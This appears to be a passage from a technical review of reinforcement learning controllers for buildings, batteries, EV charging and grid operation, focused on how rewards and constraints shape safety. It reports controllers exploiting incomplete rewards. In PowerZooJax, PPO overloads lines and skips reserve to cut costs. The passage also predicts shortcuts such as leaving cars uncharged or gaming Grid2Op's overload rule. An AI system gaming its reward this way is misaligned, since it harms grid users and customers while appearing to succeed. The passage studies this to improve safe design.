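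One remedy is to score the combined load. In *MuFlex* (2025), a single learned controller managed four simulated buildings and had to keep their total demand below a threshold. On a July test day, it cut the 4 pm peak by nearly 12% compared with the best fixed setpoint, by cooling the buildings beforehand and then letting temperatures rise gradually. The cooling switched off at 6 pm, so the buildings did not have to be cooled back down that evening. The test is therefore better evidence about the afternoon peak than about rebound.

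*Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026) deals with rebound more directly. Its learned controller sets the payments offered to households, and an energy management system in each home weighs the payment against the inconvenience of running appliances at a different time. Because the design includes a limit on grid capacity, the total load stayed close to that limit without a rebound peak. The ratio of peak to average demand fell by 22.8% compared with no demand response. These results come from one case study, and households that respond differently from the modeled ones could still shift their use to the same hours.

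### Worn batteries and uncharged cars

A battery loses capacity as it ages, and frequent or deep cycling ages it faster. Suppose a controller buys 1 kWh for 10 cents, loses 10% of it in storage, and uses the rest when electricity costs 15 cents per kWh. This saves 3.5 cents on electricity. If the wear costs 5 cents, the owner loses 1.5 cents each time, but a reward based only on electricity prices still goes up.

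Salaorni, Bianchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids*, included wear in the reward. They simulated Italian households with solar panels and a 21 kWh battery. A *microgrid* is a small local network that can run with or without the main grid. Each hour, the controller decided how much of the household's surplus or shortfall the battery should handle, and the main grid handled the rest. The charge for wear was

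replacement cost × capacity lost ÷ loss at which the battery needs replacing

The battery cost €3,000 to replace. If the owner replaces it after it has lost 20% of its capacity, each hundredth of a percentage point lost costs €1.50. This charge is easier to justify than a penalty for discomfort, because batteries have a market price.

On 28 household profiles kept out of training, costs under the learned controller were 6.7% lower than when everything was bought and sold through the grid. Grid-only operation was the best of the fixed rules, because rules that made more use of the battery lost more money to wear than they gained. Without the wear charge, those rules would have looked better than they were, and training would have rewarded a learned controller for using the battery in the same way. Salaorni and colleagues did not train a controller without the charge, so it is still only a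 prediction that one would cycle the battery too much.

The charge for battery wear also has to be accurate. An earlier type of learned controller, retrained with current market prices but a fixed outdoor temperature, hardly used the battery. Salaorni and colleagues suggest it overestimated the cost of wear. An underestimate would encourage too much cycling. In their tests, never using the battery was the best fixed rule when energy was cheap, but using it as much as possible was best when energy was expensive.

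Salaorni and colleagues also penalized infeasible actions in the reward, such as trying to take more energy from the battery than it holds. The simulator reduces such a command to what the battery can do. Without a penalty, infeasible commands don't lower the reward, so the policy can come to rely on this correction. Of the eight penalty weights they tried, from 0 to 2, 0.1 gave the best financial result, though the others still did better than most of the fixed rules. The comparison measured financial results but didn't count infeasible commands, so a policy could have scored well while depending on the simulator to correct it.

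The simplest shortcut for a controller that charges an electric car is to leave it uncharged. Adding 30 kWh at 20 cents each costs $6, so a reward that counts only the bill is highest when the car gets no charge. As with heating, a penalty for each missing kilowatt-hour works only while it exceeds the price of electricity. The penalty is also the same for every kilowatt-hour, although the driver may need the last few to get to work.

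Sanchez and Cai cite a simulation in which a controller trained with an explicit limit was 10 to 100 times better at meeting drivers' charging needs than most of the alternatives, which included standard learned controllers. The alternatives may have saved money by undercharging cars, or they may have learned badly. Finding out which would require comparing their charging bills as well as the energy they failed to deliver.

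## How do learning agents treat line, voltage and supply limits?

In simulation, a learned grid controller, or agent, has overloaded lines when doing so cut costs and the reward did not penalize it. But in the main research competitions, there is little sign that learned controllers broke limits to gain points, and they more often failed to prevent a blackout.

### One failure can cause the next

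A building takes hours to warm up or cool down, so there is usually time to correct a bad command, but power flows on a grid change almost as soon as a line disconnects. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 70 MW to a city and each have a limit of 100 MW. If a storm brings one down, the other has to carry 140 MW. If protection equipment then disconnects that line too, the failures can spread.

To meet the N-1 rule, a controller has to work out what would happen if any single component failed, as well as check the present loading. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes a learned controller that partly does this. It takes the ten actions that its neural network ranks highest and simulates each one with single lines out of service. If every action would leave some line overloaded in these simulations, the controller ignores the outage results and picks the action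 that keeps loading lowest with all lines working.

The test also leaves out line 93, because losing that line always starts a cascade of failures within three time steps, or 15 minutes. Since no action can survive that loss, testing it wouldn't help to choose between actions. But a controller that passes this test still does not meet the N-1 rule. The designers knowingly accepted this gap, so it is not a shortcut that the controller found.

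Line failures are rare, and a controller that does well without them may do very badly when they occur. In *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), PPO controllers kept a grid of 14 substations running for less than 5% of the test period on average while a simulated opponent disconnected lines. In *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), the best PPO controller tested on the same grid without an opponent kept it running for 92% of the test period.

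The grid's small size may explain part of this difference, since losing a line on such a network often leaves no workable solution. Marot, Donnot and colleagues left line failures out of the first competition for that reason (*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers*, 2019).

### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Much of the research on learned grid control comes from the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which ran from 2019 to 2023. RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, started them. A controller cannot learn by trial and error on a real network (*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, 2020), so RTE developed Grid2Op, an open-source simulator.

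Every five minutes, a controller in Grid2Op can change the grid's connections and, in most versions, the output of power stations. After changing a line or substation, it has to wait before changing the same one again. The simulator disconnects any line that stays above its limit for three steps in a row, according to *HUGO* (2024). The run ends when the grid can no longer supply all its customers.

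The 2019 competition allowed only changes to the grid's connections, and its score rewarded spare capacity. At each step, a line with loading ρ earned

1 − ρ²

points, and an overloaded line earned nothing. If a cascade of failures ended the run, the whole run scored zero.

Under this formula, bringing a line down from 140% to 105% of its limit earns nothing, while easing a line from 50% to 40% earns 0.09 points. At any single step, a controller could therefore gain more by easing a line already well within its limit than by easing an overloaded one. Only the risk of losing the whole run's score made overloads worth fixing. Marot and colleagues recognised that a learning program gets no guidance from the score once a line is overloaded. One of the few teams to finish every test run had trained its controller on a different reward that heavily penalised overloads.

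*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, which had more than 300 participants. Each test run lasted a week. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, and in the other, the share of renewable energy varied. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching a controller that never acts scored 0, and keeping the grid running all week scored 80. No participant earned any of the remaining 20 points, which were for cutting operating costs.

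The winning team, from the Chinese technology company Baidu, rewarded its controller only for keeping the grid running as long as possible. It scored 59 in the track with the opponent and 51 in the other. All the leading entries failed in nine of the 24 test weeks with the opponent. Nearly all of those weeks were in winter, when demand was highest.

Learning was only one part of these controllers. The top ten entries in both tracks simulated candidate actions before choosing one. They also relied on hand-written rules, such as doing nothing while no line is close to its limit. The runner-up in the renewable energy track used no learning, only simulations of about 200 well-chosen actions.

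### Did any controller chase the score?

The behavior closest to score-chasing came from Smart Dispatcher, a 2019 entry that followed expert rules rather than a learned policy. It kept rearranging the grid to gain spare capacity. When the grid was heavily loaded, it switched back and forth erratically, and Marot and colleagues suspect that it caused some of the overloads.

This approach also scored poorly. The organisers later rescaled the scores so that doing nothing earned 0 and a planner given future conditions in advance earned 100. On that scale, Smart Dispatcher averaged 43 over the ten test runs, while a steadier entry that combined learning with a few rules averaged 72.

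Many learned controllers let lines run close to their limits because their designers chose to allow it. Marchesini and colleagues tested a rule that takes no action until a line reaches 95% of its limit, and Zetto and colleagues set the threshold at 98%. A more cautious controller in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (2024) starts looking for a better layout at 85%.

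In the simulator, waiting under the 95% rule raised PPO's average survival on the 14-substation grid from 74% to 99% of a month. But waiting also leaves less room for error if demand jumps or another line fails, so an operator could reasonably set the threshold lower.

A reward for survival gives a controller no reason to keep more spare capacity than it needs to survive. Zetto and colleagues trained controllers that search through possible sequences of actions, much as a chess program does, and compared six rewards on 28-day runs. The best reward gave 1 point for each step on which the grid was still working, whether a line was at 50% or 99% of its limit, and 0 otherwise. Controllers trained with it survived 98.4% of the period on average.

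A more elaborate reward combined operating costs, overloads, spare capacity and closeness to the original layout. Controllers trained with it survived only 56% of the period. This reward more likely steered the search towards the wrong options than led the controllers to sacrifice the grid for points, because the search program made its final choice based only on how long the grid survived in simulated futures.

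Grid2Op's overload rule allows an unsafe shortcut. A controller rewarded for keeping the grid running could overload a line for two steps, relieve it for one, and repeat. The line would be overloaded two-thirds of the time, and the simulator would never disconnect it. This is only a prediction, since the competition reports describe no controller that did it. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is unrealistic, because real operators do everything they can to prevent overheating.

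They also tried to close this gap by training a controller to keep total overloads below a set level. It overloaded lines more severely than the controllers trained without this limit and kept the grid running for less time. Breaking the limit brought no benefit, so the controller had probably failed to learn the task.

Larger grids are even harder to control. On a grid of 118 substations with maintenance work and an opponent, the best controller that Marchesini and colleagues tested kept the grid running for an average of 28% of a month, or about eight days. They limited each training run to 48 hours, so longer training might have improved the results.

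### Saving money by overloading lines

PowerZooJax, a benchmark by Pan and colleagues, tests more clearly whether controllers break limits for gain, because it reports costs and violations separately. In its transmission task, a controller runs a network of 118 buses (connection points, roughly equivalent to substations) for a simulated day, using demand data from Great Britain. Every half hour, it decides which of 54 generators to keep on and how much each should produce.

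The reward is the negative of the operating cost, which covers fuel, starting generators and keeping them running. The reward leaves out two network limits. No line should be overloaded, and the generators that are on should have at least 5% more capacity than demand, as a reserve.

Pan and colleagues compared two learned controllers with two simple rules. PPO learned from cost alone. PPO-Lagrangian had the same reward, but training also applied a penalty for each kind of violation and raised it as long as those violations continued. The "merit order" rule starts generators from cheapest to most expensive until they cover demand plus 5%, and the "all on" rule keeps every generator on. The percentages in the table are shares of half-hour steps.

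| Controller | Cost per day | Too little reserve | Overloads, normal conditions | Overloads, line limits 15% lower | Overloads, demand 15% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | £1.58 million | 7.3% | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Merit order | £2.89 million | 1.0% | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | £3.50 million | 0 | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All on | £4.34 million | 0 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

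PPO exploited its reward. As training lowered its costs, overloads and reserve shortfalls both became more common. PPO exceeded line limits by an average of 248 MW a day, summed over all lines and time steps, compared with 1.8 MW for PPO-Lagrangian.

This was predictable because the reward left out both limits, but PPO cost a striking £1.9 million a day less than PPO-Lagrangian. Part of that difference may come from PPO-Lagrangian learning a wasteful schedule, rather than from the cost of operating safely. A comparison with the optimisation software that real operators use to schedule generators would help to separate the two, but Pan and colleagues compared the learned controllers only with the two simple rules.

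PPO-Lagrangian eliminated the reserve shortfalls but not the overloads. Reserve is the easier limit to meet because a controller can add more by turning on another generator anywhere on the network, whereas line overloads depend on where power enters and leaves the network.

The simulator tries to respect line limits when it divides production among the generators that are on. An overload therefore probably means that those generators could not meet demand without overloading a line, or that the calculation reached its limit of 200 rounds before finding a division that avoided the overload. This would explain why keeping every generator on caused the fewest overloads. Even with every generator on, lines were overloaded in 3.5% of the steps, so it is unclear whether any controller could have avoided overloads entirely.

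When Pan and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian in unfamiliar conditions by lowering every line's limit by 15%, it overloaded lines more than twice as often as before. Its cost stayed at £3.50 million, which suggests that it hardly changed its schedule. With demand 15% higher, it still kept enough reserve at every step, but overloads rose to 8.9%.

In another PowerZooJax task, a controller schedules computing jobs, cooling and a battery for a data centre. The reward included fixed penalties for unfinished work, overheated servers and power shortages, and PPO broke none of these limits. However, a program that did no scheduling also avoided all overheating and shortages, so the test was not demanding.

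### Voltage, losses and customers' supply

Wires lose energy as heat, and the loss rises with the square of the current. Equipment that draws a constant amount of power needs less current at a higher voltage. Raising the voltage by 6% therefore cuts the current by nearly 6% and the losses by about 11%. A controller rewarded only for cutting losses could earn more reward by raising the voltage to its limit and beyond.

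Pan and colleagues warn that cutting network losses often pushes voltages towards their limits, but the best controller in their demand response task reduced losses and improved voltages. In this task, a controller cuts or postpones six flexible loads to lower losses. The local network has 33 buses, and voltage should stay within 6% of nominal. In the table, each half hour that a bus spends outside this band counts as one violation.

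| Controller | Reduction in losses | Voltage violations per day |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.5% | 0.02 |
| SAC | 20.5% | 2.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 15.8% | 0.8 |
| Local voltage rule | 0.7% | 3.4 |
| No control | 0 | 9.9 |

This network has customers but no generators of its own, so voltage falls with distance from the substation, and the danger is low voltage. Cutting demand reduces the current, which both lowers losses and raises the lowest voltages, so breaking the voltage limit gave the controller no advantage here.

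PPO-Lagrangian did worse than plain PPO on both measures, although the same method helped in the transmission task. Pan and colleagues suggest that once violations became rare, training had too little information to set the penalty well, and that the controller learned an overcautious policy.

PPO's 34.5% reduction in losses also left customers without far more electricity than it saved. Each day, the controller cut about 17 MWh of demand outright and postponed another 11 MWh to save just under 1 MWh of losses, so customers went without almost 18 MWh for every megawatt-hour saved.

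The reward did not count electricity that customers wanted but did not receive. Pan and colleagues had capped how much of each load the controller could cut, so it stayed within the rules of the task. Without those caps, the best-scoring policy would probably be to disconnect the flexible loads. A utility using this reward would need to add the cost of lost supply.

Another task is closer to ordinary voltage control, with four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads on a network of 141 buses. Each device bases its actions on its own measurements, nearby voltages and a short summary of the whole network. The batteries and inverters can raise or lower the local voltage by adjusting *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without delivering net energy.

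The learned controllers cut losses by 3.8% without any voltage violations, mainly by coordinating reactive power. A conventional rule that responded only to local voltage cut losses by 1%. Pan and colleagues then narrowed the permitted voltage range from 6% to 4% either side of nominal. The learned controllers broke the new limit in 4.9 of the day's 48 steps, compared with 6.0 for the conventional rule, 7.9 for a Lagrangian version and 8.7 with no control.

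Again, the only danger was low voltage. No bus rose above the substation's voltage, even when Pan and colleagues doubled the solar capacity. A controller that behaved well in these tests could therefore still raise the voltage above the upper limit to cut losses in conditions they did not cover, such as a sunny afternoon on a street full of solar panels.

A controller can also be trained with a voltage limit and still neglect one part of the network. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave their controller separate costs for voltage violations and overloaded lines. A large language model also suggested corrections to unsafe actions from earlier runs, and a simulator checked the corrections before the controller learned from them. In tests on grids of 36 and 118 buses, this controller kept the grid running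 longer and had lower safety costs than standard SAC.

The voltage cost is based on the share of buses outside the permitted range. On a 118-bus grid, one bus with a dangerously low voltage adds less than one percentage point to that share, just as one very cold room may barely change a building's average temperature.

### From the simulator to the control room

RL2Grid, PowerZooJax and the competition reports describe tests in simulators, not on live grids. Pan and colleagues state that good results on their benchmark do not guarantee safe operation of a real power system. Marchesini and colleagues call RL2Grid only a first step and report that operators still change the grid's layout by hand.

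European grid operators have taken a direct part in the research. Staff from RTE and from TenneT, which runs the Dutch transmission grid and part of Germany's, helped organise the 2020 competition. Staff from RTE, Germany's 50Hertz and Britain's National Grid ESO worked on RL2Grid. Marot and colleagues, who organised the competition, envisage assistants that recommend actions to human operators rather than a fully autonomous controller.

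State Grid of China, the country's largest grid company, also took part, and its team came third in both tracks in 2020. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, helped to run the competition. Their involvement shows interest in the technology, but not whether grid operators in China or North America use learned controllers, either to advise staff or to act alone.

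*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* argues that operators must be able to audit a controller's recommendations, even when the controller only advises them. Zetto and colleagues likewise want future controllers to explain each change to the grid, so that operators can trust them as decision-support tools.

The simulators also need to be more realistic. Marchesini and colleagues note that real transmission grids can have thousands of buses, while the largest grid in RL2Grid has 118. They also note that Grid2Op runs on synthetic data. Grid2Op lets a controller connect any component in a substation to either busbar, which real equipment often does not allow, so a policy could come to depend on a rearrangement that operators cannot carry out.

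## Can a controller be trained to respect limits?

Designers can make a limit an explicit constraint in the training problem instead of choosing a penalty for breaking it. In simulation, this has usually reduced violations without eliminating them. PowerZooJax's Lagrangian controller, for example, always kept enough reserve but still overloaded lines. In one simulated house, controllers trained this way used more energy than the conventional controller they were meant to improve on.

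### A limit on the expected total

In a constrained Markov decision process, each step produces two separate numbers. One is the reward, such as energy use with a minus sign. The other is the *cost*, which here means the size of any violation, such as the number of degrees outside the comfort band. Training looks for the policy π that gives

the highest J_r(π) for which J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected total reward, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is the most violation the designers will allow. A large enough energy saving can outweigh a penalty, but it cannot outweigh this limit, because the problem rules out any policy whose expected violations exceed d.

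The limit applies to an average over many runs, so a single day can still far exceed it. Suppose the owners of a house allow an average of 2 K h of discomfort a day. That adds up to 730 K h a year, so the house could be 15 degrees too cold for a whole weekend and still meet the limit if there were no discomfort on any other day.

Most training methods also discount the total. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 15-minute steps, a degree of cold 24 hours from now counts only 38% as much as a degree now. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) adds that an expected total does not show whether the present command is leading towards a violation.

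### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The Lagrangian method solves this problem by turning the limit back into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ × (J_c(π) − d)

The number λ, called the *multiplier*, acts as the penalty weight. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ itself:

new λ = λ + η × (estimated J_c − d)

Here η is a small step size, and the software keeps λ between zero and a chosen maximum. The penalty rises when the policy causes more discomfort than the designers allow and falls when it causes less.

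This can go wrong in the simplified house from earlier, where leaving the heat pump off scores best when the weight is below 0.067. Suppose the allowance is 2 K h a day, η is 0.0001 and λ starts at 0.05. The best policy leaves the heat pump off, and the day's total is 480 K h. The update adds 0.0001 × 478 to λ, raising it to about 0.098.

Heating is now worthwhile, so the discomfort drops to zero and λ falls by 0.0002 at each update. After 156 updates, λ is below 0.067 and the best policy is again to stop heating. If each update covers a day, the house from then on goes unheated for one day in every 240. Its average discomfort is 480 ÷ 240 = 2 K h a day, which is the limit the designers set.

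A real building would not switch so sharply, but Hao and colleagues warn that these updates can be unstable in practice. Some versions of the method damp the changes in λ. Developers also need to check the final policy, because training could stop just after λ has fallen too low.

### One house and twelve penalty weights

Liebeskind and colleagues compared treating comfort as a limit with treating it as a penalty. They used a BOPTEST simulation of a 192 m² house in Brussels, home to a family of five. A 15 kW heat pump warms the floors, and there is no cooling. Every 15 minutes, the controller sets how hard the compressor works.

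The researchers trained two learning algorithms, SAC and DDPG, at twelve penalty weights from 0.02 to 2, and ran model predictive control (MPC) with the same weights. They also trained a Lagrangian version of each algorithm that allowed no discomfort, and built an MPC version with a penalty large enough to act as a firm limit. The table gives averages over three two-week periods held out from training and tuning.

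| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (K h) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC, weight 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, weight 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, weight 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC, firm limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG, Lagrangian version | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| SAC, weight 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, weight 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |

The best policy at the lowest weights was never to heat. MPC began heating at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11. Raising the weight changed energy use most when the weight was between about 0.05 and 0.4.

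The Lagrangian controllers did not meet their limit of zero expected discomfort because no policy could. Some training runs started with the house already outside its comfort band, and without cooling, a house that starts too warm stays too warm for a while, so every policy had some expected discomfort. The update could therefore only raise the multiplier, which reached its maximum of 100 in all ten training runs.

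These controllers therefore ended up with an ordinary penalty weight 50 times the highest of the twelve. In this house, a weight of 2 penalizes one kelvin-hour as much as about 8 kWh of electricity use, and a weight of 100 penalizes it as much as about 400 kWh. SAC-Lagrangian used 12% more energy than the conventional controller, while SAC with a weight of 2 used 16% less.

The extra energy improved comfort only slightly. At weights between 0.05 and 0.4, avoiding one more kelvin-hour of discomfort took roughly 0.1 to 0.6 kWh for the whole house, whereas going from SAC at weight 2 to SAC-Lagrangian took about 25 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided. Even that improvement is uncertain, because discomfort varied between training runs by about half its average. For DDPG, the Lagrangian version's advantage in comfort was much smaller than this variation.

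Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm. At a weight of 2, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use, while switching to the firm limit raised energy use by 7% for MPC and by 30 to 33% for the learned controllers. The conclusion does not extend to comfort, because MPC caused half as much discomfort as the learned controllers at the same weight. The increase for the learned controllers would probably also have been different with another maximum for the multiplier, such as 10.

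### Allowing a little discomfort

A small allowance above zero can make training easier. Sanchez and Cai, whose constrained controllers cut an office's electricity bill with little discomfort, used constrained policy optimisation. At each update, this method looks for a small change to the policy that raises the reward and keeps the estimated total violation within the allowance, d. If it finds none, it reduces the violation regardless of the effect on reward. The method has no multiplier that builds up over time.

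Training became unstable when the discomfort allowance, d, was zero, because it kept focusing on the little discomfort that remained and made no progress on cost. An allowance of 0.1 was enough to avoid this. Even the highest allowance tested, 5, led to much less discomfort than an ordinary penalty with similar electricity costs.

Sanchez and Cai found that their simplest controllers, which used linear policies, also trained more steadily than those with neural networks. They suspect that the method's approximations caused some of the neural networks to get worse late in training. One of the best linear controllers saved 22.7%, slightly more than MPC, but only because it allowed about 0.5 K h of discomfort over the month.

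### How large does a penalty need to be?

A penalty with a fixed weight leads to the same best plan as a firm limit if the penalty grows linearly with the violation and its weight is above the limit's *shadow price*. The shadow price is the increase in energy use, or whatever else is being minimized, per unit of violation avoided. In the simplified house, it is the break-even weight of 0.067 kWh per kelvin-hour.

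*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of MPC that differ only in whether comfort is a firm limit or a penalty. The tests used the Smart Buildings Challenge, the competition based on Google's simulator. On the 30 training scenarios, the best penalty weight tested scored 0.2% better than the firm limit, but on 48 buildings not used for tuning, it scored 3.9% worse.

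The result varied because the shadow price depends on the building and the climate. The penalty version did 11.6% worse in Phoenix but no worse in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. With a lower weight, the controller had been only 7.5% worse in the training scenarios, but it gave up comfort in almost every new building and scored nearly five times as badly. A very high weight avoids this problem, but then the penalty gives the same results as the limit.

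Owners do not always want a firm limit. The competition's scoring values comfort at about four times its shadow price, so the best plan is to keep rooms within their comfort band. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with comfort valued below its shadow price, the penalty version scored up to 28% better. An owner who values comfort that little would accept less of it to save money, and a firm limit would prevent that saving.

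Chen and colleagues then trained PPO controllers in three ways. One used the competition's fixed penalty, one used the Lagrangian method, and one replaced any command predicted to take a room out of its band with the nearest acceptable command. The table shows the results on four test scenarios, in thousandths of a point per step. The total score includes energy, carbon and comfort, and lower numbers are better.

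| Training method | Comfort penalty, 50,000 steps | Total, 1.2 million steps | Total, 3 million steps | Comfort penalty, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.9 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Lagrangian | 21.3 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Corrected commands | 0.14 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The controller with the fixed penalty never learned to keep rooms comfortable. The penalty was well above the shadow price, so better comfort would have improved the controller's score, and the failure was therefore not an unsafe shortcut. Chen and colleagues suspect the training signal was too weak. All the zones shared one reward, so the effect of a single cold room was hard to detect. The Lagrangian method kept raising the penalty until the effect was large enough to detect.

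The controller whose commands were corrected protected comfort from the start but later began using more energy, and the researchers have not established why. The Lagrangian controller's comfort penalty rose from 0.6 to 1.6 in the test scenarios between 1.2 and 3 million steps, even though it was still falling in training. A controller can therefore learn to respect a limit in the buildings it trains on but do so less reliably elsewhere.

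### Eight houses and a safety certificate

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, an August 2026 study, instead trained controllers with an ordinary weighted reward and then tried to prove that one of them was safe. The simulation represented eight small houses at a research site in Ben Guerir, Morocco, as eight zones sharing one outdoor heating and cooling unit. Every ten minutes, the controller chose a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone.

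| Controller | Electricity in a year | Time with any zone outside 20–26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 8,330 kWh | 46.6% |
| PPO | 8,126 kWh | 15.4% |
| SAC | 6,034 kWh | 37.8% |

Both learned controllers beat the simple rule on energy and on time outside the band. SAC cut electricity use by 27.6%, but discomfort varied widely between zones. The most crowded zone had 10,713 K h of discomfort over the year, an average of 1.2 degrees outside the band. With PPO, a typical zone had 615 K h.

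The study attributes this to people heating the crowded zone faster than SAC's policy allowed for. It could also be an unsafe shortcut, because the reward added up discomfort across the zones, and cooling the crowded one may have lowered the reward more than the discomfort penalty did. Comparing the two policies' total reward would help to settle this, since a higher reward for PPO would mean that SAC had failed to learn the better policy.

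The certificate relies on limits to how sharply commands and temperatures can change. The researchers calculated how sharply the policy's commands could change when its measurements changed slightly. They then estimated from simulated data how sharply the next temperatures could respond to changes in commands, weather and current temperatures. Finally, they measured the gaps between recorded situations.

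Together, these figures gave a safety buffer of 0.997 °C. If every recorded situation leads to temperatures at least that far inside the band, every situation close enough to a recorded one should also lead to temperatures inside the band. The study reports a margin of 2.003 °C, calculated by subtracting the buffer from half the width of the band.

This margin applies to the calculation, not to how far the rooms stayed from their limits. The proof requires the recorded temperatures to stay between about 21 and 25 °C, but the year that the study presents as confirmation only shows them staying between 20 and 26 °C. The estimates of how temperatures respond also come from observed cases, so the data could be missing a case in which temperatures respond more strongly.

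The certificate does not apply to the PPO controller in the table either. The researchers had to train another version with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort, because policies trained with more weight on energy ran closer to the limits and reacted more sharply. The certified controller may therefore save much less energy than the ones that produced the headline savings.

### Penalties that start before the limit

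With the Lagrangian method, the penalty rises only after training has found too much violation. A *barrier* method adds a penalty that grows as the policy approaches the limit. A common form is

penalty = −(1/t) × ln(d − expected violation)

where ln is the natural logarithm and t controls how suddenly the penalty rises. With t = 1, the penalty is 0 when 1 K h of the allowance is left, 2.3 when 0.1 K h is left and 4.6 when 0.01 K h is left. At the limit it becomes infinite, so no energy saving can justify reaching it.

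An untrained policy usually exceeds the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. Practical versions replace the steepest part of the curve with a straight line, so that larger violations still receive larger penalties. This makes training possible, but because the penalty is no longer infinite, the policy can still exceed the limit.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control* (Zhang, Frison and colleagues, 2024) applies a log-barrier version of SAC to home heating. It also introduces a simulator, I4B, because this kind of training can need a lot of data. The barrier keeps some distance from the limit, but if the limit applies to an expected total, a mild month with few violations can still offset a large violation on a very cold day. The controller also has to estimate its own violations, and if the estimate is too low, the barrier starts in the wrong place.

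### Training for the worst cases

Designers can protect against rare disasters by limiting the average violation in the worst runs instead of the average across all runs. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which at the 5% level is the average violation in the worst 5% of runs.

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze to illustrate the difference between limiting the average penalty and limiting the penalty in the worst runs. A short route normally has a penalty of 2 points, but 15% of the time a guard appears and the penalty is 20. A longer route always has a penalty of 4. The limit is 5, and the short route's average is 4.7, so a controller trained on averages took it every time. In the worst 5% of runs, the short route's penalty is 20, so a controller that must meet the limit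 in those runs should take the longer route.

An existing worst-case method, WCSAC, found the long route in only 60% of its training runs. In the others, it was too cautious to explore and did not reach the goal by either route. McCarthy and colleagues' version tries uncertain actions more readily during training and found the long route in every run. When the guard appeared only 10% of the time, success rates fell to 30% for WCSAC and 80% for the new version.

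Another test used a simulated building with a battery, solar power and random power cuts lasting up to several hours. A cautious controller should keep some charge in the battery in case the power fails. The limit on discomfort was 720 points over a 720-hour month.

| Controller | Average discomfort | Worst 5% of months | Penalty for grid demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 773 | 861 | 606 |
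| WCSAC | 623 | 700 | 1,418 |
| McCarthy and colleagues' version | 630 | 703 | 1,299 |

Both worst-case methods kept the average of the worst months within the limit, but they more than doubled the penalty for demand on the grid. SAC-Lagrangian exceeded the limit even on average, so its lower demand penalty came partly from breaking the limit. During power cuts, McCarthy and colleagues' version spent about 11% less time outside the comfort band than SAC-Lagrangian, and WCSAC spent about 4% less.

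Worst cases are hard to learn about because they are rare, with only five in 100 simulated months belonging to the worst 5%. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC bases its penalty on a learned estimate of the risk. If this estimate is too low early in training, the penalty stays too small and the controller breaks its limit. The newer method bases the penalty on the violations that occurred. Neither WCSAC nor McCarthy and colleagues' version guarantees safety during training, so developers would still need a simulator.

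Hao and colleagues try to detect trouble before it happens. Suppose a house needs three hours to warm up, the family gets up at 7:00, and the heating is still off at 5:00. The house may be within its night-time limit, but it will be too cold at 7:00 whatever the controller does next. Hao and colleagues therefore train the controller on a risk score that rises as a violation gets closer. In its simplest form, the score is

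γᴺ

where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and 15-minute steps, a violation two hours away scores 0.92 and one a day away scores 0.38. If the policy never breaks the limit, the score is zero.

If a change would improve the reward but increase this risk, the method removes the part of the change that increases the risk. Hao and colleagues prove that each such update improves both the reward and the risk, but the proof assumes exact calculations that real training can only approximate. In a simulated emergency-braking task, the controller stayed safe from every starting point they tested and came within about 1% of the best possible result on average. They have not tested the method on buildings, which react much more slowly than brakes.

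### Learning from old records

Controllers can also learn *offline*, from stored operating data, which avoids trying out risky commands on real equipment. In simulated buildings, controllers that Wang, Li and colleagues trained this way broke temperature limits less often than the controllers they replaced.

The danger comes from commands that rarely appear in the records, as in Luo and colleagues' chiller plants, where the old controller had varied its commands very little. A learning program has to predict the results of unfamiliar commands, and some predictions will be too favourable. Training tends to pick the commands with these overly favourable predictions because it selects for the best predicted result.

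Many offline methods penalise commands that differ too much from the ones in the records. This makes the controller safer, but also keeps it close to the old controller's behaviour and limits what it can save.

Violations are especially hard to learn about from records because they are rare. Suppose a building stores a measurement every 15 minutes for a year, and the old controller broke its limit 0.1% of the time. Only 35 of the 35,040 records show a violation. If training uses random batches of 256 records, about 77% of the batches contain no violations. A network that never predicts a violation would still be 99.9% accurate on these records. An old controller that broke its limit less often would leave even fewer examples of what happens beyond it.

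Offline training also only postpones the risk. The new policy must eventually run in the building, and its commands may lead to conditions that never arose under the old controller.

### Is model predictive control a simpler answer?

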